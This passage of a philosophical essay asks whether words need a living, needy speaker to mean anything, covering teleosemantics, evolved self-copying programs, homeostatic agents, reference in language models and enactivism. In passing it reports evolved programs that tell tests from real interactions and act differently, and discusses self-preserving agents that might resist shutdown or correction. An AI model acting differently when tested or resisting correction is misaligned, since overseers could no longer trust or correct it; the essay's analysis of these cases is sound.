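$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

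where $k$ is the number of steps it took and $C$ is the severity of what Cicala and colleagues call the metabolic penalty. If $C$ is 0.7, a program that takes 100 steps has a chance of about 0.86, and one that takes 500 has a chance of about 0.32, hardly better than failing.

The programs evolved to copy themselves and to solve the task. As the penalty increased, they also stopped sooner after finding the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved a way to tell the test from an interaction. The software put the input, a number from 0 to 15, in a particular storage slot during the test, but always put 0 there during an interaction. Some programs checked the slot and stopped early only if it held a number other than 0.

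On Millikan's theory of content, a number other than 0 in the slot could come to represent a test, because treating it as one helped earlier programs get copied. The programs can also be wrong, since they treat a test as an interaction when the input is 0. Selection may therefore have given them very simple semantic content. It is much less clear that selection gave them a need, because a slow program doesn't run out of anything and only loses some chances to be copied.

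### An agent that estimates its own fitness

None of these programs keeps track of how well it is doing overall. Van Hateren (2015) argues in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* that organisms do, and that aboutness comes from this tracking.

Every organism has a true fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, which van Hateren defines as its expected rate of reproduction at that moment. It drops when food is scarce and reaches zero at death. An organism can't measure it directly but can form an internal estimate, $f_{\text{est}}$, from what it senses. The estimate controls how much the organism varies its behaviour or structure:

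$$\text{variance of change} \sim \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

Suppose a bird's estimate falls from 2 offspring a year to 0.5. If the variance of its behaviour were exactly inversely proportional to the estimate, the variance would quadruple, and the bird might try unfamiliar food or move to another wood. The changes are random, and many will make things worse, which lowers the estimate and leads to more change. If one helps, the estimate rises and the bird mostly keeps its current behaviour. The method can work despite many failures because the few successful variants multiply, and Van Hateren reports that it does work in evolutionary simulations. He reserves it for changes whose effects the organism can't foresee, since an organism that knows what will help can just do it.

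He argues that $f_{\text{est}}$ is about $f_{\text{true}}$ because organisms whose estimates stopped tracking their true fitness would have died out. The parts of the estimate inherit this aboutness. One part might stand for the number of predators nearby, and another for something the organism wrongly treats as relevant. Animals can also combine several parts into a broader symbol such as "danger", and communication aligns different animals' symbols.

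This lets the theory account for mistakes, which Menant's definition struggled to do. But like a need to avoid whatever stings, an estimate of fitness doesn't determine whether a warning is about acid or bleach. The link with reproduction is also a problem, because a woman of eighty can no longer have children, so her true fitness as van Hateren defines it is zero, but her word "acid" is still about acids. He could reply that she inherited her ability to refer from ancestors who did reproduce. Content would then depend on history, as in teleosemantics, rather than on any drive she has now.

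Van Hateren identifies three unsolved problems for anyone who wants to build such an agent. It would have to reproduce by itself and gather its own materials and energy, whereas the computer supplies these to the self-copying programs. It would need a design that could evolve indefinitely. And its builders would have to supply a first version of $f_{\text{est}}$ that tracked the agent's real prospects.

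Van Hateren also thinks there are compelling reasons not to build such a machine. A population of them would sometimes grow exponentially, which he calls a plague, and would compete with living things for resources. A designer could try to replace reproduction with a safer goal, such as moving fast. But the agent's estimate would then no longer track its fitness, so on his theory its symbols would lose their aboutness. If the machines kept reproducing on their own, evolution would also gradually turn the safer goal back into reproduction. People could control the breeding, as farmers do with livestock, but he thinks this would presumably be unethical if the machines were intelligent enough to reason with symbols.

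### From staying alive to limiting anxiety

Even if one of these routes worked, the machine would have only the constraint of a paramecium or an insect. For the second stage, Menant relies on a story about how our ancestors acquired human constraints. *Proposal for an evolutionary approach to self-consciousness* (Menant, 2014) begins about six million years ago with primates much like today's apes. They represented other members of their group as existing in the world. They also had a limited representation of their own bodies and actions, but didn't yet represent themselves as whole beings. When they began to identify with one another, the two kinds of representation started to merge, and each primate gradually came to represent itself as existing too.

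Once primates could identify with others, one that saw a relative attacked by a hyena felt some of the relative's fear and pain in addition to its own. Menant supposes that anxiety rose dramatically as a result. *Evolutionary Scenario linking the Nature of Self-Consciousness to Anxiety Management* (2017) suggests two ways primates may have limited it. Some stopped developing the ability to identify with others, and today's great apes may be their descendants. Others reduced the causes of suffering by communicating, imitating one another and working out what others were thinking. These abilities were useful in other ways and strengthened identification further, which may have accelerated evolution towards humans. Menant therefore regards limiting anxiety as a key human constraint, though we mostly act on it unconsciously.

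This could explain how one human constraint evolved, but there is little evidence for it. We can't tell from fossils how anxious anyone was. Primates also had at least one other solution, which was to recognise distress without sharing much of it, as an experienced nurse can. Chimpanzees sometimes comfort the loser of a fight, so their ancestors can't have given up all concern for others.

Menant mentions the psychologist Michael Tomasello in connection with the debate about whether apes identify with one another. Tomasello and his colleagues argued in 2005 that apes understand a good deal about what others are trying to do, but that only humans are strongly motivated to share goals and attention. Their account of what makes humans different has little to do with anxiety.

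Experiments with hidden food illustrate the difference. A person hides food in one of two containers and points to the right one. Infants of about 14 months usually choose that container, while chimpanzees often choose at random. Chimpanzees do much better if the person strains to reach the container, as if to take the food. They seem to recognise that someone wants the food but not that someone is trying to tell them where it is. Upbringing also matters, since apes raised among people tend to do better with pointing.

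In Grice's terms, the chimpanzees that choose at random miss the speaker meaning of the gesture. A hungry chimpanzee wants the food, so a lack of need doesn't explain the failure. A lack of anxiety doesn't seem to explain it either. When an adult suddenly stops taking part in a shared game, toddlers often try to get the adult to start again, even though nobody is suffering. Young chimpanzees in the same experiments didn't try. Menant could still say that limiting anxiety explains why the motive to share evolved, but early humans also had to cooperate to get food, which could explain it without a surge of anxiety.

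Culture then supplies much of what people can mean. A child who learns the word "prime" gets a concept that mathematicians developed over many generations, and doesn't have to derive it from a need. If Tomasello is right, a machine with a constraint to limit anxiety would still need something like shared goals and a community to learn from before it could be a speaker. It isn't obvious that a machine must be alive to have these.

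### Whether evolution would produce our constraints again

An engineer might hope to get human constraints by letting machines evolve for long enough. Some products of evolution recur. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs arose in several quite different languages. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that the most successful self-copying programs relied on, another method of copying evolved. Machines that evolved in the physical world would need energy and would have to avoid serious damage, at least until they had reproduced, so they would probably develop something like a stay-alive constraint.

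Human constraints are less likely to recur than a stay-alive constraint. In Menant's account, the same ancestral primates gave rise both to humans, who have to limit the anxiety that comes from identifying with the suffering of others, and to apes, who avoided that anxiety. If close relatives with similar bodies diverged this much, machines with different bodies and surroundings could easily end up with constraints unlike either. Octopuses evolved complex brains separately from us, but most live alone and never meet their parents. It's hard to see how that life would produce a constraint like the human one.

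Software evolution gives a smaller example of how much the route can vary. Cicala and colleagues traced which solutions to earlier tasks had led to solutions to harder ones. When programs had to evolve their own copying, solutions to the same task had more varied ancestors across runs than when the researchers built copying into the system. But programs with built-in copying solved more of the harder tasks.

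### Constraints without human values

Menant warns that a machine with human constraints might still lack human values. He gives the example of people who satisfy the constraint "look for happiness" by making others suffer. He also suggests that limiting anxiety might contribute to wicked behaviour.

Yoshida and Man (2025) studied a much simpler version of this problem in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their first simulation, one agent controls the food and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping at each step. The agent with the food can eat, which keeps its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

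The agent learned to reduce its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the agent passes the food, it has a one in ten chance of losing energy, which is an expected penalty of about 0.29. It gets nothing in return without the added term, but with it, the rise in its partner's energy reduces the agent's drive by about 1.47, so passing the food is better. If both have low energy, eating reduces the agent's drive more than sharing does, so the agent should feed itself first.

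The trained agents' behavior largely matched this calculation. Agents whose objective included only their own energy rarely shared, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. Agents with the added term did share, and those that could see their partner's energy passed food more often when their partner needed it.

In a second simulation, the agent had to carry the food to its partner. Yoshida and Man also tested versions in which an agent couldn't read its partner's energy directly and saw only an outward expression of it, made up of five numbers. The agent learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy and used this to interpret its partner's. The table shows roughly how many steps both agents survived. Where there are two figures, each is for a different form of the partner's expression.

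| How the partner's need affected the agent | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could perceive it | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| It became part of the agent's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

The first simulation's result follows almost directly from its setup. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for an agent that cares only about its own energy, so such agents were unlikely to learn to share. The experiments still show that an agent can have a need and recognise the same need in another without caring whether the other's need is met. If a designer replaced the plus sign in the formula with a minus, the agent would benefit from its partner's hunger, and its skill at reading expressions would make it better at cruelty.

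The added term also resembles identification in Menant's story, since another's distress becomes partly one's own. But Menant thinks the ancestors of today's apes stopped identifying with others, and these agents had no way to stop. An experimenter could add an action that let an agent look away and feel less of its partner's need. The agent would presumably look away if that took less effort than carrying food.

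Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, are more hopeful that care can grow out of vulnerability. They argue that an agent that can be damaged and die will try to keep its options open, as in Guckelsberger and Salge's work on empowerment. Over a long enough period, many of its options will depend on other agents, so it will have a reason to protect those agents too. Because it is part of the world and can't fully control even its own body, it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. They add that machines might develop motives "fundamentally alien" to us if they never face these conditions.

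People often come to care about those they depend on. But an agent that protects others only to keep its own options open has no reason to continue once they stop being useful to it. A farmer can look after a dairy cow well and still send her to slaughter when she stops giving milk. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's experiments in support, but the researchers wrote the partner's need into the agent's drive, so it didn't emerge from the agent's own vulnerability. They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a pet move around more. That agent's goal was to keep as many actions and situations as possible open, and it counted the pet's situations too, so its design also gave it a direct reason to help.

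They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected. But they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shared our priorities. However, sharing a priority can also cause conflict. Two shipwrecked sailors with one bottle of water might fight because they both want to live.

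### Whether anyone should build a machine with needs

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that a needy machine might itself be harmed. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that nobody has a good theory of suffering, and that a conscious machine could suffer in ways we failed to recognise. Since people can copy software easily, they might also create suffering on an enormous scale before noticing the mistake.

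Metzinger's argument applies only to machines that might feel something. If a robot had to maintain its own body but felt nothing, unmet needs might harm it only in the way a drought harms an oak, and few people would think it wrong to build one. But a machine that did feel would very likely be able to suffer if its needs went unmet, and engineers have no reliable way to tell the two kinds apart.

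Building caring machines also risks creating suffering. In Yoshida and Man's design, one agent's distress adds to the other's, which leads the second agent to help. If the agents could feel, both would suffer when one was in distress and nobody managed to help it. A designer would need a good reason to accept that risk. Wanting a companion that really cares might be one, but wanting a machine whose word "acid" is about acids would be one only if semantic content depends on having a need.

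## The objection that meaning needs no living body

A machine's word "acid" could be about acids without the machine needing anything, if something other than need can connect words to things. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several such connections. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues mention, about half of the researchers who build language systems agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

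### Borrowing words from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) begin *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with two patterns that look alike. Ants crawling through sand at a picnic leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He had never heard of Peano until he read this claim in a very short article, which was wrong because Gödel proved it. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

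Luke's only real belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't be what connects his word with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who thought a word's history connects it to what it refers to. Some people gave the name to Peano, others picked it up from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke through the article. Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" refers to beeches.

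Applied to language models, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A speaker's word refers to a thing if the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the word traces back to that thing. The speaker needs no experience of it and no true beliefs about it.
2. The text that developers use to train a model consists of words that already have such histories.
3. A model that learns from this text and converses with people may belong to the community.
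4. If it does, its words refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the usual reasons for excluding models from the community are unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that models belong to it. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages by reading his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano.

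It is hard to see how Izzy's being alive would help make him a member, though a defender of the survival claim could say that this is why he counts as one. Luke has to eat, but his word "Peano" would presumably refer to the same man if he didn't.

The argument concerns what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, so the argument doesn't establish speaker meaning. It may also require the model to have a certain intention. Kripke held that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you haven't borrowed the name in this sense. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be undemanding, since small children can refer to things. They leave open whether models can have it, and they acknowledge that someone might argue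 that intending requires consciousness or goals of the agent's own.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that existing theories of reference fit humans too closely. They imagine a bank's neural network that gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from the calculation alone, since with different training the same starting network might have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the network's causal history. For names, they suggest that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant source of a set of information it received in training.

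This removes the need for an intention, but the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye point out that many people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer dominates the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would apparently be talking about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that information from the present conversation should count too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that everything has causes, but not every effect represents its cause. That seems right, and a theory of reference has to say which causal histories count. Teleosemantics is one attempt that appeals to functions.

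Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs, and thinks we should use the second kind to judge whether a model's output is meaningful. A word's meaning depends on a language that already exists, so a system without mental states that have content might still use words meaningfully. On one theory Grindrod applies, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a model can use a name but can't be a "producer", which is roughly a person who knows the name's bearer and keeps the name attached to it.

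A defender of the survival claim could therefore fall back on the weaker view that only living things can start a chain of reference, though machines can join one later. But on this view, a lifeless machine's words could still have semantic content.

### Content from a concept's role

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation until it can use their words correctly. It still couldn't pick out a coconut, because it has never connected the word with the thing. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus is missing only part of the word's meaning.

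They point out that plenty of meaningful expressions refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". Even "postage stamp" gets little of its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These would all count as stamps because, roughly, you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, the meaning of a concept lies mostly in its *conceptual role*, its relations to other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Reference is one optional part of that role.

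Text contains evidence of these roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Whether a particular model has learned the roles then depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and knowing that it was trained to predict words isn't enough to settle the question.

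The theory works well for "seven is prime", which Menant's definition handled badly. The concept of a prime is related to the concepts of whole number and division, and these relations are the same for the student revising for an exam and the bored passenger on the train, whatever their constraints.

Explaining meaning by a word's role works less well for "water". In Putnam's thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, the word "water" had the same role on both planets, but it referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

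Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even the word "and" needs more than a role in inference to have its meaning. That role seems to consist of two rules: you may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and each of them from "A and B". An AND gate in a computer chip follows the same pattern, but its ones and zeros may stand for high and low voltage, or bright and dim light. The pattern amounts to the word "and" only if A and B are already things that can be true or false.

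These are good reasons to doubt that role alone is enough for semantic content, but a need to survive wouldn't supply what is missing. If the chip had to keep its own battery charged, its ones and zeros would be no closer to standing for propositions. In the water case, a connection with the liquid is missing, and a community's history of using the word can supply it. Piantadosi and Hill can accept adding this connection because they already allow reference as part of some roles. They also think that perception and agency like ours might produce the richest and most human-like understanding in machines.

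### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers (2024) asks in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* whether a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna gave an early version of the idea. He described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a purer case, an AI system with no inputs, no outputs and no mental imagery. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.

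Such a *pure thinker* seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should accept what is conceivable as possible unless we find a reason not to. He looks for such a reason in theories that base thought on sensory images, links with the environment, bodily processes or action. He finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on each of these, but not that all thoughts do. For example, the concept of red may well involve the experience of seeing red, but the concept of two doesn't seem to involve anything similar.

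Pure thinkers would have a limited range of thoughts. Chalmers expects that they could think about themselves, numbers, causes and laws, and could speculate that something outside them was causing their thoughts. They couldn't fully possess the concepts of redness or pain. They also couldn't think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, since that arguably requires some causal connection with him. If a pure thinker could also exchange text with people, using his name could provide that connection, as it does for those of us who have only read about him.

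Chalmers is arguing about senses, not survival, and he says that he hasn't addressed arguments that thought requires biology. The floating man senses nothing, but he still needs food to live. To extend the argument to survival, we would have to imagine a thinker that needed nothing, such as one that proved theorem after theorem but would be no worse off if it stopped. Such a thinker seems about as easy to imagine as Chalmers's own case.

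Enactivists would probably deny that we had imagined thinking. Chalmers considers a similar response, that a machine might only be "schminking", or doing something just like thinking but without its hidden essence. He doubts that our concept of thinking is so narrow, and adds that schminking would matter just as much. We can't settle this by imagining cases, because the two sides disagree about what they are imagining. But in the case of arithmetic, enactivists have the harder task, because they need to explain what the prospect of dying adds to the thought that one plus one is two.

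### Motivation without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, challenge the idea that an intelligent agent must have an organism's motivation. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. In their view, prediction needs no grounding, as language models show, but the other three do. An agent can't pursue a goal unless it ranks some states of its environment above others, and a system can't do this if it has learned only which symbols tend to follow others. An agent also has to act and observe what happens. Ma and Narayanan argue that it can do all this in a digital environment.

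Supporters of this objection imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and uses the internet. Somebody tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a certain date. It might sell code fixes and small programs, work out which earns more per hour, and do more of that. A person helps by transferring money and completing bot checks, but only on the agent's instructions.

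Against theories that ground intelligence in homeostasis and autopoiesis, Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". In their view, organisms became intelligent because staying alive in a changing world is hard, so another sufficiently hard goal could have the same effect.

This is plausible for intelligence, and it bears somewhat on semantic content. If an agent with no camera or metabolism misreads the word "refund" in a contract, its account balance will eventually show the mistake. But this doesn't show that anything matters to the agent. If the agent went bankrupt, it would fail at its task, but only the person who set the task would lose money. Ma and Narayanan don't claim otherwise, since they allow that an algorithm that only follows instructions and doesn't care about anything could be intelligent.

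They also use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space. A factory robot is embodied in that sense, but most enactivists would say that it lacks the kind of body that matters. For an enactivist, survival is what makes anything good or bad for the organism, not just one of its goals. Showing that another goal could produce equally clever behaviour therefore doesn't show that it could make things good or bad for an agent.

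### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an utterance has meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions and beliefs about words, and that language models don't have them. They reject the idea that a word's history or role is enough to give it meaning.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. So Sita's intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the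 speaker has to determine which language is in use. For instance, "there is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and the word takes its meaning from whichever concept is in the thought that leads her to speak.

A being that had concepts, knew what words meant and spoke because of what it thought would meet every condition that Hattiangadi and Schoubye set, even if it had no drive to survive. The speaker does have to want or intend to express something, but it could want to tell someone about a bat without wanting to live. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that today's models mean nothing, this would support the survival claim only with a further argument that having concepts or intentions requires a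 need.

They make several arguments against the models. Software breaks text into tokens that often don't match words, and it assigns "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. Its choice of the next token is also partly random. By contrast, when somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls what she believes about the F train and says it.

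The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod explains how a model then revises each word's vector in the light of the words around it. In simplified form,

$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the vector of a nearby word and $a_j$ is an attention score, which says how much that word should contribute. "Bat" therefore ends up with one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. Grindrod also cites a study of a model called BERT, in which researchers trained small classifiers on its vectors. They found that the vectors carried information about parts of speech and about which expressions refer to the same thing, although nobody had marked these features in the training text.

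The argument from training would also prove too much. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but Sita doesn't give directions with the intention of leaving descendants. Developers can turn off a model's randomness, and it would be surprising if that gave the model intentions it had lacked.

These replies show only that models may have what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intention a model might have. In the first, the model's words come from an internal representation of what they mean, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. In the second, the model plans what it will achieve by saying something. Piantadosi and Hill think current models probably have some of each. Speaker meaning in Grice's sense requires more, because the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the speaker's intention.

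Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need to explain why meaningless output is so useful. They say that we give it an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we take "bats" to mean the animals because nothing else would be relevant. This explains how we interpret the answer, but not why the answer is usually true under that interpretation. If we pretended that a competent speaker had made the ants' trails, we would still learn nothing about bats. Presumably the model's answers are often true because the people who wrote its training text meant something and were often right. If so, the meaning of the training text helps to explain the output, which is much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

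Hattiangadi and Schoubye resist this with another thought experiment. Suppose the training text came from people who spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would produce the same model, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a child on Twin Earth could have a brain just like that of a child here, and nobody concludes from this that the children's word "water" refers to nothing.

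### Whether language needs something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make an enactivist case against language models. They regard language as an activity that people carry on together, of which text is only a partial record. They say it has three features that models lack:

- *Embodiment.* Speakers rely on tone, gesture and shared bodily experience, and they can turn to that experience when words fail.
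- *Participation.* Speakers steer a conversation together and repair it when it goes wrong. One study they cite found that people ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds.
- *Precariousness.* Speakers have something to lose.

Birhane and McGann illustrate all three with "algospeak". Social media companies use software that hides posts containing words such as "dead", so people write "unalive" instead, and sex workers call themselves "accountants". The users badly want to go on talking about these subjects, and others understand the new words because they share the situation that produced them. By contrast, Birhane and McGann say language models have "nothing at stake".

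Users of algospeak usually risk losing a conversation or their place in a community, and they can lose either without dying. Birhane and McGann allow for this, since they say that precariousness can belong to a living body, a skill or an interaction between people. If a precarious interaction is enough for language, a speaker needs something to lose but not necessarily a life. However, they also say that the goals people pursue in conversation are ultimately grounded in the needs of organic bodies. That claim would make a living body necessary, and they defend it mostly by referring readers to earlier enactivist work.

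Chen and Chen built their mortal agent to meet these three conditions. When they removed its mortality, it kept the link it had learned between wording and response. This is only weak evidence against Birhane and McGann, since the agent chose among four fixed texts and could not invent a word like "unalive". But it suggests that some parts of using language don't require precariousness.

Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence is also out of date. They wrote that nobody could navigate the real world by a model's output, because nothing reliably connects that output to the world, but a model with a search tool can now look up whether the F train is running. They accept that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, though they say fluent text could never be evidence that the engineers had succeeded.

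Their argument concerns what speakers do and why they care, so it applies mainly to speaker meaning and significance. Someone could accept all of it and still hold that when a model uses the word "Peano", the word refers to Peano.

### Froese's dilemma

Enactivists used to hold both that fluent, sensible language required sense-making and that sense-making required a living body. Together, these claims imply that no lifeless machine could use language well. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Tom Froese argues that language models are now fluent, so either they make sense of things without being alive or their kind of competence doesn't require sense-making.

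Froese had earlier taken the second option in a paper with Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs. The 2023 version was titled *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, and a later version *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that people's understanding leaves patterns in what they write, and that a model can recombine these patterns without understanding anything. They compare its output to a collage, and language to a glove that has taken the shape of the hands inside it, which a model moves electronically with no hand in it. Readers supply the missing context and imagine an author.

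One example that Durt and colleagues discuss is Google's model LaMDA, which generated a statement that it had a very deep fear of being switched off. An engineer took this as a sign of sentience. Durt and colleagues reply that the frightened computer, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the confession of a "very deep" fear are both clichés.

The competence that needed explaining then was fairly modest. Their opening example is a believable answer the model GPT-3 gave to a survey about people's experiences of the pandemic. A mathematical proof is much harder to explain in the same way. Suppose a model proves an open conjecture and writes the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

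This proof can't depend on readers charitably filling in missing context, because Lean doesn't fill anything in. The proof also bears on an old argument by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that the real difficulty for AI was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. At each point in a proof there are countless valid steps, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since it has exact rules and nobody has to read a face or a tone of voice. Durt and colleagues could still say that the model only recombines patterns from mathematical writing. But human proofs also recombine known techniques, so this doesn't distinguish the model's work from that of mathematicians.

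Such a proof doesn't show that the model makes sense of anything in the enactivist way. The gap in Wiles's proof mattered to him, but a gap in the model's proof would be a gap whether or not it mattered to the model.

Froese now takes the first option. He proposes that enactivists recognise language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body, and then work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. He gives two main reasons. The first is that models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, so it is harder to maintain that they are mindless. The second is that competence without sense-making would threaten the enactivist claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

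The second reason is weak. Birhane and McGann remark that we learn little about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus, and in the same way lived experience could be essential to how people use language even if machines manage without it. The first option also makes it unclear what "sense-making" means. Enactivists introduced the word for relating to the world in terms of what is good or bad for one's own continuation, and a model that proves a theorem is no more likely to continue than one that fails. If the word now means only picking out what is relevant to a task, then models do make sense of things, but so does a chess program within the limits of chess. Froese himself, in a 2009 paper with Ziemke, objected to calling a thermostat's agenda its own concern. To apply the term to models in its original sense, he would have to say what is at stake for them.

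Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, stay closer to the second option. For enactivists, two people talking make sense of things together, each with their own needs and norms. A model can't be such a partner, they argue, because it depends on people to maintain it and gets its standards from training. But they think it is more than just another tool, since talking with it can change how a person thinks and speaks. They call this kind of exchange *susceptive sense-making*, in which the human takes up and carries all of the meaning and is the only one with a stake in it.

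They expect this to make more work for the user, even though the model seems easy to talk to. In one study they discuss, when people began by explaining a task, ChatGPT gave them a long answer before they had finished, so they learned to word their openings to prevent it.

In 2023, Durt and colleagues attributed the understanding to the people who write the training text and read the output. Cuffari and colleagues also consider what happens to the person during the exchange. Their account fits a chat about someone's problems better than it fits a model working alone. A model may take thousands of steps that nobody reads between receiving a problem and returning a proof, so no user is supplying meaning during those steps. Mathematicians gave the problem its meaning beforehand and can make sense of the proof afterwards, but that doesn't explain how the model got from the problem to the proof.

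The second option still requires enactivists to give up less than the first. They can keep saying that things matter only to living beings, provided they stop treating the ability to use language well as a sign that something matters to the speaker. They would also have to give up the claim that an agent must be alive to use language well, but Froese's choice requires that too.

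## What people and models know of things they have never felt

Chalmers imagined a thinker without senses, but some real people have lacked one kind of experience since birth. A very small number can't feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. If people had to feel pain to understand it, we would expect those with this condition to misjudge what hurts others.

### People who have never felt pain

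In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues gave such patients three tasks. First, the patients rated how painful situations would be from verbal descriptions, and their ratings did not differ from a control group's. They were also about as ready as the controls to infer pain from a person's face. In the third task, they watched video clips of painful events in which no one visibly or audibly reacted. The patients rated the pain in these clips significantly lower than the controls did, their ratings varied more, and the clips upset them less. The patients' judgements of pain were closely related to how empathic they were, which was not true of the controls.

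In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched other people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy, reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded in both groups. According to The Psychologist, only the patients showed a link between empathy scores and activity in midline regions that help people take another's perspective. The researchers suggested that the patients use this ability to compensate for being unable to simulate the pain. Marco Loggia, commenting on the study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, compared the patients to a man trying to understand menstrual pain.

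These results bear mainly on semantic content. A patient who says that a broken ankle hurts is talking about the same pain as everyone else, and is right. The silent clips suggest that past pain helps people estimate how much an injury hurts when the victim doesn't show it. Speaker meaning seems unaffected, because a patient can still warn a friend about a hot pan and intend the friend to recognise the warning.

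The patients also have much the same needs as other people, including the need to avoid injury. Injury is often worse for them, because someone who feels no pain may go on walking on a broken ankle. So they are evidence that a person can understand pain without having felt it, but not that a being without needs could understand it.

### What people born blind know about colour

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University have asked a similar question about sight. In a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021), Bedny describes an intuition, going back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

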